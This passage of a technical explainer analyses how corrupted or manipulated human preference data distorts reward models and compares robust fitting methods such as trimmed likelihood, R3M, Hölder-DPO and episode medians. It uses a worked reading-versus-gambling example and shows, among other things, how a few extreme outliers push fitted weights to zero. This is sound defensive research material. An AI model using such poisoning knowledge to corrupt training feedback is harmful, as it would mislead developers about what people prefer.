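Another way to corrupt preference data is to flip answers at random. Suppose each choice has a probability c of entering the record as its opposite, whichever option the person chose. The observed share for the better option is then

(1 − c)p + c(1 − p) = ½ + (1 − 2c)(p − ½)

The learner infers which option the person prefers from how far the share of choices is from one half. Random flips at rate c multiply this distance by 1 − 2c, which is positive whenever c is below one half, so flips below that rate weaken the apparent preference but never reverse it, however inconsistent the person is. A learner that knows c can undo the shrinkage, and some loss functions do this.

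Manipulating whole evenings at a rate of 0.4 brings the pooled fit to zero, but random flips at the same rate still leave reading with a share of 0.56 and a reward difference of 0.24. Random flips partly cancel out because they change some choices in each direction, while manipulation toward gambling only changes reading to gambling. A developer who tested a preference learner by flipping answers at random would therefore overestimate how much one-sided manipulation it could withstand.

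### Why fitted weights shrink towards zero

Most reward models describe options by several features and fit a weight to each by logistic regression. Victoria-Feser (2002), in *Robust Inference with Binary Data*, distinguishes between wrong recorded answers and extreme features in the data for such models. Data points with both faults are especially damaging.

Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck (2002) proved in *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator in the Logistic Regression Model* that adding any fixed number of outliers leaves the fitted weights of a logistic regression bounded. Some statisticians had claimed that one outlier could drive them to infinity, as it can in linear regression. However, a few badly placed outliers can bring all the weights arbitrarily close to zero.

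The fitted weights have an upper bound, even if the added answers are extreme, because people are inconsistent. Maximum likelihood minimizes the total loss, where the loss for each recorded choice is minus the logarithm of its predicted probability. With all weights at zero, every choice has probability one half and a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, so the best fit can't average more than this per choice. Very large weights would make the person's occasional choices against their usual preference almost impossible, and the loss from those choices alone would exceed the total for zero weights.

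No such limit keeps the weights away from zero. Suppose a person chooses 100 times between two items that differ only in price, by £1, and picks the cheaper one 80 times. The fitted weight on each pound saved is ln 4, or 1.386. Now add one manipulated choice in which the person pays £60 more than necessary. At the original weight, that choice would have a probability of about e^(−83), so keeping the weight would make the whole record extremely unlikely.

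The best weight for all 101 choices is exactly zero. At a weight of zero, each choice pulls the weight up or down by half its price difference. The 80 choices of the cheaper item pull it up by 40 in total, the 20 others pull it down by 10, and the manipulated choice pulls it down by 30. If the manipulated choice has an even larger price difference, the best weight becomes slightly negative, then approaches zero again as the difference grows.

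Croux and colleagues showed that, for a model with d features and a constant term, adding 2d answers is always enough to drive the weights to zero if the added answers' features are extreme enough. With 1,000 genuine answers and 20 features, that is 40 answers, less than 4 per cent of the enlarged record. For each feature, the proof adds two answers with the same extreme value and opposite outcomes, so any confident prediction at that value makes one of the two very unlikely.

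They also tested this on a well-known medical data set, in which the volume and rate of a breath predict whether the blood vessels in a finger constrict. The weights fitted to its 39 observations were 5.22 and 4.63. When one observation with the wrong outcome was added, both weights moved towards zero as its features became more extreme, and the share of cases classified correctly fell to nearly 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

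One remedy is to discard observations whose features lie far from the bulk of the data before fitting. In a simulation with 100 genuine observations and 11 outliers, the ordinary fit was badly biased, while the fit with this remedy was almost unbiased. The outliers' features had ten times the variance of the genuine ones, or about three times the spread, so many of them stood out. In the evening example, this method would remove nothing, because every choice is between the same two options and so none has unusual features. The estimate shrinks there because manipulated choices are numerous.

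An adversary that replaces genuine answers instead of adding false ones can make the weights infinite, but it has to remove the inconsistency that kept them finite. In the evening example, it would have to replace every choice of gambling with reading, or the reverse.

### Why a reward near zero is easy to miss

Weights of zero are easier to overlook than infinite weights, because people are indifferent between many things, so zero is an ordinary value for a reward difference. Croux and colleagues therefore count a logistic fit as broken when its weights shrink to zero as well as when they become infinite. They point out that weights shrinking to zero are harder to detect because the standard errors, which estimate the uncertainty of the weights, grow without limit only when the weights do.

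In the evening example, with 1,000 evenings and a contaminated fraction of 0.4, the learner has 10,000 choices, split about equally between reading and gambling. The estimated reward difference is close to zero, and the usual standard error is 0.02. A learner relying on these figures would conclude with high confidence that the person is indifferent between the two, although on sober evenings the same person chooses reading four times as often as gambling. The result would look the same for someone who chose entirely at random, because choices reveal only the ratio of reward to noise.

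Methods that select features can drop one that matters if outliers have shrunk its weight. The LASSO, a common one, adds a penalty that sets small weights to exactly zero. *Robust Parametric Classification and Variable Selection by a Minimum Distance Criterion* (2011) shows that five or ten outliers are enough to shrink a logistic weight noticeably, and uses a further simulation with 999 irrelevant features to study the LASSO on such data. A reward model that lost a feature this way would completely omit something the person cares about.

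Grouping the choices by evening would expose the problem in the example. If the person chose at random, about 25 per cent of evenings would contain exactly five choices of reading. In the contaminated record, only 1.6 per cent do, because the choices on nearly every evening lean strongly one way or the other.

### The median over evenings

One way to use the grouping is to count the choices of reading each evening and take the median. Dividing the median by ten gives an estimated probability of reading, and its log-odds give a reward difference. The table compares this estimate with the pooled fit, assuming a very large number of evenings.

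| Contaminated fraction ε | Share of choices for reading | Reward difference, pooled fit | Median choices of reading out of ten | Reward difference, from the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 1.39 | 8 | 1.39 |
| 0.10 | 0.725 | 0.97 | 8 | 1.39 |
| 0.20 | 0.650 | 0.62 | 8 | 1.39 |
| 0.30 | 0.575 | 0.30 | 7 | 0.85 |
| 0.40 | 0.500 | 0 | 7 | 0.85 |
| 0.45 | 0.463 | −0.15 | 6 | 0.41 |
| 0.49 | 0.433 | −0.27 | 5 | 0 |
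| 0.51 | 0.418 | −0.33 | 2 | −1.39 |

The median stays at eight until about 26 per cent of evenings are manipulated. It is still seven at 40 per cent, where the pooled fit no longer shows the preference at all. The median's perfect score at low contamination is partly due to rounding, since a count can't change by less than one, but its advantage at 40 and 45 per cent is large enough to change the learner's conclusion.

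When ε is just above one half, the median does worse than the pooled fit. The median falls from five to two between ε = 0.49 and ε = 0.51, which makes the estimated preference for gambling as strong as the sober preference for reading. The pooled fit gives a much weaker preference for gambling because it still averages in the sober evenings. The median reflects whichever kind of evening is more common, so it recovers the sober reward only while sober evenings are the majority.

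The threshold for the median follows from the formula for single choices. The median favours reading when more than half of the evenings have at least six choices of reading. Each evening thus acts as one vote, and the relevant probability is no longer p but P, the chance that a sober evening produces a majority for reading. If manipulated evenings never do, the median ties at

ε* = 1 − 1/(2P)

For p = 0.8 and ten choices, P is 0.967 and the threshold is 0.483, compared with 0.375 for the pooled fit in the worst case. For a person who reads with probability 0.6, evenings of ten choices raise the threshold only from 0.17 to 0.21, and evenings of fifty choices would raise it to about 0.45. Longer episodes make each sober episode a more reliable vote, which brings the threshold closer to one half but can't take it past that.

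### Why a single choice cannot look like an outlier

With one choice per evening, P equals p and the median loses its advantage. A sober person sometimes gambles, so a single choice to gamble is compatible with both conditions and gives no reason to remove it. Ten such choices in one evening could justify removal, because a sober person with p = 0.8 would make them only about once in ten million evenings.

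Ruckstuhl and Welsh (2001), in *Robust fitting of the binomial model*, found the same division in the more general setting of estimating a probability from counts of successes in m trials. No estimator is more robust than maximum likelihood, here the overall share of successes, when m = 1, but some are when m is larger. They describe maximum likelihood as already quite robust because each observation is bounded. Contaminating a fraction ε of the choices can therefore move the share by at most ε, though that can still be enough to reverse a weak preference.

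Grouping observations by source can reduce the error that contamination causes. *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Qiao and Valiant, 2017) considers many sources that each supply a batch of k observations, where an adversary controls a fraction ε of the batches. For single observations, an error of order ε is unavoidable, as *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Chen, Li and Moitra, 2019) notes. Qiao and Valiant showed that batches reduce the smallest achievable error to order ε/√k, and that no method can do better even with unlimited batches. In the evening example, by contrast, the pooled share is wrong by 0.75ε however many choices each evening contains.

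The factor √k comes from comparing whole evenings. If two people's probabilities of reading differ by a small amount δ, the distributions of their counts over k choices differ by roughly δ√k. An adversary who controls a fraction ε of the evenings can change the distribution of counts by at most about ε, so they can make the two people indistinguishable only if δ is smaller than about ε/√k. With a hundred choices per evening, the largest difference the adversary can hide is about a tenth of what they could hide among single choices.

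Qiao and Valiant's method for a choice between two options counts how many batches contain no choices of reading, how many contain one, and so on up to k. It then looks for a narrow range of reading probabilities that could have produced nearly the same distribution of counts, apart from a small share of corrupted batches. Unlike the median, it uses the shape of the whole distribution, and its estimate is not restricted to whole numbers of choices.

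Qiao and Valiant's proof covers only contaminated fractions below 1/900, although they say this bound can be relaxed somewhat. *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (2019) gives a faster algorithm that works for any fraction below one half, and tests it in simulations up to 0.49. Grouping data into batches does not raise the one-half limit, as Qiao and Valiant point out, because the symmetry behind it remains.

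The gain from batches depends on sober episodes being similar. If the sober probability of reading varies by up to η between evenings, because of tiredness or a good book, the error bound gains a term of order η that longer evenings do not reduce. The learner also needs to know where each episode begins and ends. If the manipulation affected individual choices at random instead of whole evenings, every evening would contain a similar mixture of sober and manipulated choices, and the median would do no better than the pooled fit.

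## Trimming and robust losses

A median over evenings works for estimating a single number. Most reward models have many weights or are neural networks, and no simple median exists for them. Robust methods for preference data therefore usually keep the likelihood but count an answer less when it is improbable under the current reward.

For each comparison, let the margin m be the fitted reward of the option the person preferred minus that of the option they rejected. The Bradley-Terry model gives the person's answer probability σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). In an ordinary fit, each answer pushes m upward with weight σ(−m), the model's probability for the opposite answer. This weight is close to zero when the person's answer is very likely under the model and close to one when it is very unlikely, so the least likely answers have the most influence on the fit. Trimming removes these answers, while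 robust losses limit their influence.

### Trimmed likelihood

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, fit the reward to the best-explained part of the data. Their input is N pairs of trajectories with the person's preferences, and the contaminated fraction ε. They assume a reward that is linear in known features, with weights θ, and maximise

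Σ_{i in S} ln P_θ(answer i)

over both θ and the set S, which must contain (1 − ε)N comparisons. They call their contamination model Huber contamination, but it is the strong version, because their attacker inspects the data first.

Trying every set S would take far too long, so the method alternates between two steps. Starting with all weights at zero, it keeps the (1 − ε)N comparisons with the highest likelihood under the current weights, then refits the weights to those comparisons. Neither step can lower the likelihood of the kept set, and the method stops when the gain falls below ε². The result is approximately a stationary point, where small changes no longer help, but a different set might still fit much better. Because the attacker can also alter the features, the method rescales them and filters out extreme ones before starting these steps.

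The guarantee concerns the policy that a planner computes from the fitted reward. Its value falls short of the best possible value by at most

f(ε) + 2C√(Hd) × (ε/ξ) × exp(2L + √ln(1/(2ρε)))

Here f(ε) is the planner's own error, H is the number of steps in a trajectory, d is the number of features per step, L is a bound on the size of a trajectory's features, ρ is the probability that the bound fails, and C is a constant. The number ξ measures coverage, which is how much the compared trajectories differ in the direction where they differ least. The proof requires ξ to be at least 5ε.

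This condition is strict when there are many features. Suppose a trajectory's features form a vector with 20 entries and length at most 1. The squared length of the difference between two such vectors is at most 4, so in some direction the average squared difference is at most 4/20 = 0.2. Then ξ can't exceed 0.2, so the theorem covers contaminated fractions only up to 0.04. At that fraction, with L = 1 and ρ = 0.05, the exponential factor is about 77. The bound therefore shows how the error scales with ε but gives little information about its size.

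When the data cover every direction well, the error shrinks almost in proportion to ε. Mandal and colleagues also treat data that cover only the behaviour relevant to a good policy. Their bounds then scale with √ε or the fourth root of ε (0.2 and about 0.45 for ε = 0.04), depending on the coverage condition. They describe their simulations, which use a grid world and linear rewards, as preliminary and leave tests on large language models to future work.

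In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) extend the method to several agents with different rewards. Each comparison carries one answer per agent, and the learner runs a separate trimmed fit for each agent. They measure the error as the sum of what each agent could gain by changing its behaviour while the others kept theirs. The bound scales with ε or √ε, again depending on coverage, and grows with the number of agents. The method still needs ε as an input, and ε must be below one half. The guarantees assume linear rewards, so they don't extend to neural reward models. Nika and colleagues made this assumption partly because they knew of no corruption-robust likelihood method for more general models.

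### One hundred evenings, 45 of them manipulated

In the example of reading and gambling, a learner that trimmed a fifth of the individual choices from a record of only sober evenings would remove every choice to gamble and infer an infinitely strong preference for reading. Trimming whole evenings makes more sense.

Suppose 45 of 100 evenings are manipulated. The learner is given this number, so it keeps the 55 evenings that a single reward explains best. The calculations below assume that evenings of each kind have their expected mix of choices.

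If the learner keeps the 55 sober evenings, the best fit is the sober reward. The log-likelihood of an average sober evening is 10 × (0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = −5.00, so the total for all 55 is −275.

The learner could instead keep the 45 manipulated evenings and fill the remaining ten places with the sober evenings on which the person gambled most. The person chose reading about 61 times out of 100 on those ten evenings and about 22 times on the manipulated evenings, for a total of 84 out of 550, or 15 per cent. The best fit to this set is a reward difference of −1.72, with a log-likelihood of −234.

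Since −234 is higher than −275, maximising the trimmed likelihood selects the second set. This discards 45 sober evenings, keeps every manipulated one and yields a strong preference for gambling, although most evenings were sober. The manipulated evenings are kept because they are more regular. A person who gambles 95 per cent of the time is easier to predict than one who reads 80 per cent of the time, so an average manipulated evening has a log-likelihood of −1.99 under its own reward. That is about three units higher than for an average sober evening under the sober reward, and over 45 evenings the difference outweighs the poor fit of the ten sober evenings that remain.

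| Manipulated evenings out of 100 | Evenings kept | Log-likelihood, sober set | Log-likelihood, manipulated set with the least typical sober evenings | Fitted reward difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | −300 | −339 | 1.39 |
| 42 | 58 | −290 | −301 | 1.39 |
| 43 | 57 | −285 | −280 | −1.43 |
| 45 | 55 | −275 | −234 | −1.72 |

Trimming recovers the sober reward exactly with up to 42 manipulated evenings, while the pooled fit no longer favours reading at 40. At 43, the trimmed fit completely reverses the preference. The median over evenings still favours reading at 45, so it is more robust than trimming on this record.

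The alternating procedure of Mandal and colleagues would usually reach the same wrong answer. The weights start at zero, so every choice has probability one half, all evenings tie, and the first set is arbitrary. In a random set of 55 evenings, reading is chosen about 46 per cent of the time. The first fit therefore slightly favours gambling, and the next step keeps the 55 evenings with the fewest choices of reading.

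The classical breakdown point measures only whether the estimate stays finite, so it does not rule out a wrong sign. Müller proves that a fit keeping h of N data points stays finite as long as the number of bad points is below both N − h + 1 and h − d + 1, where any d clean points are enough to keep the estimate within bounds. An evening spent entirely on reading sets no upper limit on the preference for reading. About 11 in 100 sober evenings are like that, so d is 12 here. With 57 of 100 evenings kept, the theorem guarantees a finite estimate for up to 43 manipulated evenings, but the estimate at 43 has the wrong sign.

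If the manipulation made the person erratic instead, trimming could succeed even when more than half of the evenings were manipulated. Suppose 55 of the 100 evenings were manipulated, and on those evenings the person chose reading with probability 0.4. The 45 sober evenings would have a log-likelihood of −225, against −291 for the 45 evenings with the most gambling, so trimming would keep almost exactly the sober evenings. Trimming favours the more regular behaviour, so it recovers the sober behaviour only if manipulation makes people less predictable.

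The learner also needs to trim the right share of evenings. If it drops 45 evenings as a precaution from an entirely sober record, it removes the evenings with the most gambling, and the estimate rises from 1.39 to 2.07. If it drops only 10 evenings when 30 were manipulated, the 20 manipulated evenings that remain pull the estimate down to 0.57.

### R3M and bounded influence

R3M, the method in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024), keeps every comparison but gives each one an offset δ that can account for a surprising answer. It replaces the probability σ(m) with σ(m + δ), so a positive offset makes the answer more probable without changing the reward. To keep the offsets from accounting for every answer, R3M adds a penalty λ|δ| to the loss of each comparison. This penalty sets most offsets to exactly zero, which matches the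 assumption that only a few answers are wrong.

The method alternates between updating the offsets and the reward. For a given reward, the best offset has a closed form:

δ = max{ ln(1/λ − 1) − m, 0 }

R3M caps the weight of every comparison in the reward update at λ. If m is below ln(1/λ − 1), the offset δ raises m + δ to that value. The answer's probability is then σ(ln(1/λ − 1)) = 1 − λ, and its weight is 1 minus this probability, or λ. If m is above the threshold, the offset is zero and the weight is the usual σ(−m), which is at most λ.

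With λ = 0.1, for example, the threshold is ln 9 ≈ 2.2. Answers with margins of −10 and 2 both get weight 0.1. An implausible answer's influence is bounded but never disappears, and many such answers can still outweigh the genuine ones.

In the evening example, the cap doesn't change where the preference reverses. If the fitted difference r is above the threshold, each choice of reading pulls it up with weight σ(−r) and each choice of gambling pulls it down with weight 0.1. On a sober record these balance when 0.8 × σ(−r) = 0.2 × 0.1, which gives r = 3.66, far above the sober value of 1.39. With 30 per cent of evenings manipulated, r is 2.53. At 40 per cent, reading and gambling have equal shares, and the estimate jumps from about 2.2 to about −2.2. R3M reverses at the same fraction as the pooled fit but fits a much stronger preference on either side of it. It gives each comparison a separate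 offset, so it can't use the grouping of choices by evening.

Bukharin and colleagues prove a bound for a finite number of states and actions. Let s be the number of corrupted labels among n. The mean squared error of the fitted reward differences is then at most

(4/k²) × (4s/n + C₀|S||A|/n)

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, C₀ is a constant, and k is a constant that depends on the size of the rewards and offsets and is at most one quarter. The second term disappears as n grows. The first disappears only if s grows more slowly than n, so that the corrupted share tends to zero. If the share stays at ε, the first term stays at 16ε/k², which is at least 256ε. For ε = 0.1 this allows a typical error of about 5 in the reward difference, more than three times the sober difference between reading and gambling.

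Another problem is that the theorem's bound applies to the ordinary fit, so it doesn't show that the offsets help. The theorem sets the penalty to 1/n on a loss averaged over n comparisons, which corresponds to λ = 1 in the update rule above. At that value every offset is zero, because raising an offset by one unit always lowers loss by less than one unit.

The evidence for the offsets is experimental. Bukharin and colleagues trained three simulated robots on artificial preferences and measured each robot's return as a share of the return from training with the true reward. In one test, they flipped the answers with the largest true reward differences to mimic serious errors on clear cases. With an eighth of the answers flipped, the ordinary fit reached 0.84, 0.75 and 0.15 on the three robots, and R3M reached 0.87, 0.82 and 0.19. With a quarter flipped, the ordinary fit fell to 0.09, 0.21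 and 0.08, and R3M to 0.21, 0.26 and 0.16. R3M did better each time, but neither method learned much with a quarter of the answers flipped.

They also applied the offsets to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a language model to comparisons without a separate reward model. They used existing human data without adding errors, and another language model judged the results. Compared with ordinary DPO, R3M raised the win rate against the starting model from 59.9 to 64.1 per cent on dialogue and from 57.7 to 62.1 per cent on summarisation. A simpler method trained once, dropped the comparisons with small or negative margins, and trained again. It did slightly better on summarisation, at 62.6 per cent, but took twice the computation.

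### Correcting for a known flip rate

If answers flip at random with a known probability c, a learner can undo the effect exactly. Let ℓ(m) = −ln σ(m) be the ordinary loss. The corrected loss is

[ (1 − c) ℓ(m) − c ℓ(−m) ] / (1 − 2c)

The second term subtracts what flipped answers contribute on average, so averaging the corrected loss over the random flips gives ℓ(m), the loss on the clean answer. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) lists R-DPO, the language-model version of this loss, among the existing robust variants of DPO.

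With two options, the correction multiplies the observed share's distance from one half by 1/(1 − 2c). At c = 0.4 the factor is 5, which raises the share of choices for reading from 0.56 back to 0.8.

The correction also multiplies the chance error by 5, so the learner needs 25 times as much data to reach the same precision. At c = 0.45 the factor is 10 and the learner needs 100 times as much data, and at c = 0.5 no amount of data is enough.

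Overestimating c can ruin the fit even without manipulation. If every answer in a sober record is genuine but the learner assumes c = 0.2, the correction raises the share from 0.8 to 1 and the reward difference becomes infinite. If the learner assumes a larger c, the corrected loss has no minimum.

One-sided manipulation violates the assumption of random flips, and the correction can then increase the error. When 45 per cent of evenings are manipulated, the share for reading is 0.4625. A learner that sets c to 0.45 multiplies the share's distance from one half by 10 and gets a share of 0.125. This changes the reward difference from −0.15 to −1.95, turning a weak false preference into a strong one. When 40 per cent are manipulated, the share is exactly one half, and no value of c changes it.

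### Hölder-DPO and vanishing influence

Fujisawa and colleagues wanted a redescending loss, under which very implausible answers have no influence. They calculated how much a small amount of flipped data shifts the model that several DPO variants fit, including R-DPO, and proved that none has a redescending loss. For most, the influence of a flipped pair levels off at a constant above zero as the pair becomes more implausible.

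Their own method, Hölder-DPO, multiplies the usual weight by a power of the answer's probability:

σ(m)^γ × σ(−m)

The exponent γ is positive and defaults to 2. For a very implausible answer, σ(−m) is close to one but σ(m)^γ is close to zero, so their product is close to zero. The table compares this weight with those of the ordinary fit and R3M. Only the relative values within each column matter, because multiplying a whole column by a constant wouldn't change the fit.

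| Margin m | Ordinary fit | R3M, λ = 0.1 | Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.000000002 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.053 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.144 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.043 |

The method assumes that, near the true reward, the average of σ(m)^γ over the flipped pairs is close to zero, so the true model must assign nearly all of them a very low probability. A flipped answer about two options the person values almost equally violates this assumption because its probability is near one half. So does a flip in favour of an option the person sometimes chooses anyway, such as gambling.

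The assumption also covers only rewards near the true one. Near the manipulated reward, the sober answers look implausible and lose their influence. A redescending loss can therefore have two minima, one near each reward, and the learner needs the deeper one to be near the true reward.

This can go wrong for whole evenings. Suppose the learner applies the same kind of loss, with γ = 2, to the number of times the person chooses reading each evening, and let P(k) be the probability of k such choices. The depth of each minimum depends on that group's share of the evenings multiplied by (Σ P(k)³)^(1/3), which is larger when the counts are more predictable. This factor is 0.385 for sober evenings and 0.627 for manipulated ones, so the manipulated minimum is deeper once ε exceeds 0.385/(0.385 + 0.627) = 0.38. Like trimming, the redescending loss favours regular behaviour, and here it reverses at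 an even lower ε.

### Estimating the contaminated fraction

Trimming and loss correction both need to be told how much of the data is bad, but Fujisawa and colleagues derive an estimate of it from the fitted model. Flipped pairs have almost no influence near the true reward, so the fit effectively sees only the clean part of the data, (1 − ε)D. The method multiplies the model by an extra scale factor w to match this. The best w should then be close to 1 − ε, and it has a closed form. Let pᵢ be the fitted probability of answer i divided by the sum of these probabilities over all N answers. Then

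w = [ (1/N) Σ pᵢ^γ ] / [ Σ pᵢ^(1+γ) ]

and the estimated contaminated fraction is 1 − w. The method sorts the comparisons by fitted probability and marks that share of them, starting with the least probable, as mislabelled.

This formula gives zero only if every answer has the same fitted probability, so it counts ordinary inconsistency as contamination. In an entirely sober record of reading and gambling, with the reward fitted perfectly, 80 per cent of the answers have probability 0.8 and 20 per cent have probability 0.2. With γ = 2, w is 0.86, and the formula gives 14 per cent as the share of bad answers.

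In their first experiment, Fujisawa and colleagues trained a language model to continue film reviews in a positive tone. They used only comparisons in which a separate sentiment model scored one text clearly above the other, 10,000 in all, and randomly flipped up to 40 per cent of the preference labels. Hölder-DPO produced better texts than the other methods at every level of contamination, and its estimate of the flipped fraction was accurate up to about 20 per cent.

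Beyond that level the estimate depended on γ. With 40 per cent of the answers flipped, the method estimated 24 per cent at γ = 2, 41 per cent at γ = 6 and 44 per cent at γ = 8. At γ = 2, 93 per cent of the answers it marked as flipped had been flipped, but it found only about 55 per cent of all the flips. At γ = 6, 83 per cent of the marked answers had been flipped, and it found 86 per cent of all the flips. Someone who knew the true fraction could choose γ to match it, but the estimate is supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

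On a second data set, where GPT-4 had written the preferred answers, the method detected flipped pairs almost perfectly. The preferred answers probably differed from the rejected ones in consistent ways, which would make flips easy to recognise.

Fujisawa and colleagues then analysed Anthropic's HH data, a widely used set of human preferences about helpful and harmless dialogue, without adding any errors. The method estimated that about 25 per cent of the labels were wrong, in line with earlier reports of inconsistent feedback in these data. After they removed the comparisons it marked as mislabelled, every training method they tried produced answers that GPT-4 rated higher. Ordinary DPO on the cleaned data did better than Hölder-DPO on the original data.

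The improvement shows that the marked comparisons were unhelpful for training, but not that their labels were wrong. When the researchers read examples, they often found requests that a model should refuse, where both responses supplied the information anyway. People comparing two bad responses may disagree without anyone being mistaken. R3M's result on the same collection is another reason for caution, since Bukharin and colleagues found non-zero offsets for only 1.2 per cent of the dialogue comparisons. The two methods used different language models and settings, and the data contain no independent record of which labels are wrong.

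### Bounds on the total corruption

The methods above work on a fixed data set. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study a learner that acts while it collects preferences. In each of K episodes, the learner produces one trajectory, and a person compares it with a fixed reference. An adversary sees each answer and may flip up to C of them in total.

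One method limits the influence of each comparison before the answer arrives. A false answer does the most damage when it concerns features that the learner has rarely seen, because few other answers contradict it. The method computes an uncertainty u for the features of each new trajectory and gives the comparison the weight min{1, χ/u}, where χ is a preset threshold. Each flipped answer can then shift the estimate by at most a fixed amount, measured relative to the learner's uncertainty. The learner adds the total possible effect of C flipped answers to its margin of error.

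Ni and Lai measure performance by regret, the total reward the learner loses compared with the best policy. If the learner wants good results on average and knows how its actions affect the environment, the bound has the order

(d/κ) × (√K + C)

up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of reward features and κ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward differences into choice probabilities. The first term is the cost of learning from clean data, and per episode it shrinks to zero. The second grows in proportion to the number of flips. If the adversary flips a fixed share ε of the answers, then C = εK, and the bound on the loss per episode never falls below about dε/κ.

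Ni and Lai mainly study a risk-averse learner, which judges a policy by the average of its worst outcomes. When that average covers the worst fifth of outcomes, the penalty for clean learning rises by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, but the penalty for corruption rises fivefold. False answers about rare, bad trajectories do more harm when the policy's score depends on those trajectories.

The method was tested on a small artificial problem with two reward features and 6,000 episodes. When 20 answers were flipped, its total regret was about 2,600 to 2,700 under four kinds of attack, compared with 5,400 to 5,500 for the same method without the weights, though 20 flips are only a third of one per cent of the answers.

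A learner that ignored corruption sometimes had lower regret than the robust one because it explored less cautiously, but corruption made its stated margin of error invalid. With 80 answers flipped, under 1.4 per cent of the total, the true reward fell outside that margin in all ten runs. The robust method avoided this only because it received an upper limit on the number of flips in advance.

### Voting with a preset level

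*RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) treats each comparison as a vote. It fine-tunes diffusion policies, which control a robot by refining random noise into an action step by step. In an idealised version of the method, a candidate policy gets a vote from every comparison whose answer matches its own ranking. With clean, consistent answers, the true policy gets all N votes. If some answers may be false, the learner accepts every candidate with at least (1 − v)N votes, where v is a preset conservativeness level. The accepted candidates include the true policy as long as at most a fraction v of the answers are false. In practice, smooth votes replace the yes-or-no ones so that the policy can be trained with gradients.

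They tested this on simulated robots that could already do a task in several ways, using preferences to steer them towards one. In the simplest task, a robot had to pass obstacles on the left. Training raised its success rate from 20 per cent to 88 per cent with clean preferences, 86 per cent with 20 per cent of the preferences flipped at random, and 84 per cent with 30 per cent flipped. On a harder task, stacking three blocks in a given order, the success rate after training fell from 52 per cent with clean preferences to 41 per cent with 30 per cent flipped.

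Vatsa and colleagues derive their method without assuming a particular distribution of errors, but it still depends on how many errors there are. On two of the five tasks they set v according to the flip rate, for example 0.3 for 20 per cent flips and 0.4 for 30 per cent. On the other three they kept it at 0.45. A separate test with 20 per cent flips showed that v had to match or slightly exceed the true rate, and that setting it to 0.8 discarded useful comparisons.

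The level also has to allow for ordinary inconsistency, because the voting argument assumes that people always act on their preferences. In the evening example, a reward that favours reading loses a vote whenever the person gambles, including on sober evenings, so it needs a level of at least 0.2 + 0.75ε. With a fifth of the evenings manipulated, that is 0.35, and a learner that set v to 0.2 would reject the sober reward. At ε = 0.4, the required level reaches one half, and the learner would have to accept a reward that favours gambling as well.

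## Reliability weights and mixture models

Trimming and robust losses change how much implausible behaviour counts in the fit. Reliability and mixture models instead infer the person's condition together with the reward. Reliability models describe how closely each piece of behaviour follows one shared reward, while mixture models let each group of episodes follow its own reward.

### A hidden reliability for each action

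Zheng and colleagues' 2014 method gives every action an unknown reliability β between 0 and 1, which serves as the inverse temperature in the softmax model. An action with a reliability near zero barely affects the fitted reward, because its probability is almost the same under every reward.

The learner needs a prior distribution that puts β close to 1 for most actions and allows it to be close to 0 for a few. Zheng and colleagues found no standard distribution between 0 and 1 with this shape, so they changed the variable to γ, with β = exp(−γ²). Full reliability corresponds to γ = 0, and β falls to 0.37 at γ = ±1 and 0.02 at γ = ±2. They gave γ a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. Its density is proportional to exp(−b|γ|) for a preset constant b.

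A Gaussian prior would be easier to compute with, but its penalty grows with γ² instead of |γ|. Suppose b = 1 and both priors have the same density at zero. Moving from γ = 0 to γ = 0.5 then lowers the log-probability by 0.5 under the Laplace prior and by 0.2 under the Gaussian. Moving to γ = 2 lowers it by 2 under the Laplace prior and by 3.1 under the Gaussian. The Laplace prior therefore makes the model discount ordinary actions less and anomalous ones more.

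The fitting procedure is a form of expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between inferring hidden variables and re-estimating the model. It first uses the current reward to infer a distribution for each γ, and from that an expected reliability for each action. Reliability stays near 1 for actions that look sensible under the current reward and is lower for those that look like bad mistakes. The procedure then re-estimates the reward, weighting each action by its reliability, and repeats both steps until the reward converges. Neither step has an exact solution, so Zheng and colleagues approximated both by random sampling.

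### Tests on grid worlds and taxi routes

The paper's first test used simulated grid worlds in which each square carried a random penalty and agents tried to reach an exit with the lowest total penalty. Ten per cent of the trajectories were anomalous, with an average reliability of 0.1, while the rest averaged 0.9. For this test the model gave each trajectory a single reliability, which is closer to treating an evening as a whole.

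Zheng and colleagues compared the method with an earlier Bayesian one that treats all demonstrations as equally reliable, and with a version of their own model that used a Gaussian prior. They measured the squared error of the inferred reward, how well the fitted model ranked the available actions, the ratio between the inferred reliabilities of normal and anomalous trajectories, and how accurately these reliabilities separated the two kinds. The version with the Laplace prior did best on all four. However, the test closely matched the model's assumptions, because the anomalous agents had the same reward as the others and differed only in acting more randomly.

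The second test used over 3,000 real taxi trips in a part of Shenzhen with about 500 road segments. The test set was 15 per cent of the trips, all with passengers. About 10 per cent of the training trips had no passenger or were obvious detours labelled by people. The true reward for each road was unknown, so the researchers measured how well each fitted model predicted the drivers' choices on the test trips. The Laplace version's negative log-likelihood was mostly around 0.04, or a probability of about 0.96 for each choice. Both baselines did clearly worse. On training data from four different days, the Laplace version was also the best at detecting trips without passengers.

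### What low reliability can't represent

Zheng and colleagues point out that taxi drivers without a passenger follow a very different policy from those with one, because they want to find a passenger quickly instead of reaching a particular destination. The model cannot represent this second goal, so it can only treat such trips as unreliable. This did little harm when about nine trips in ten were normal.

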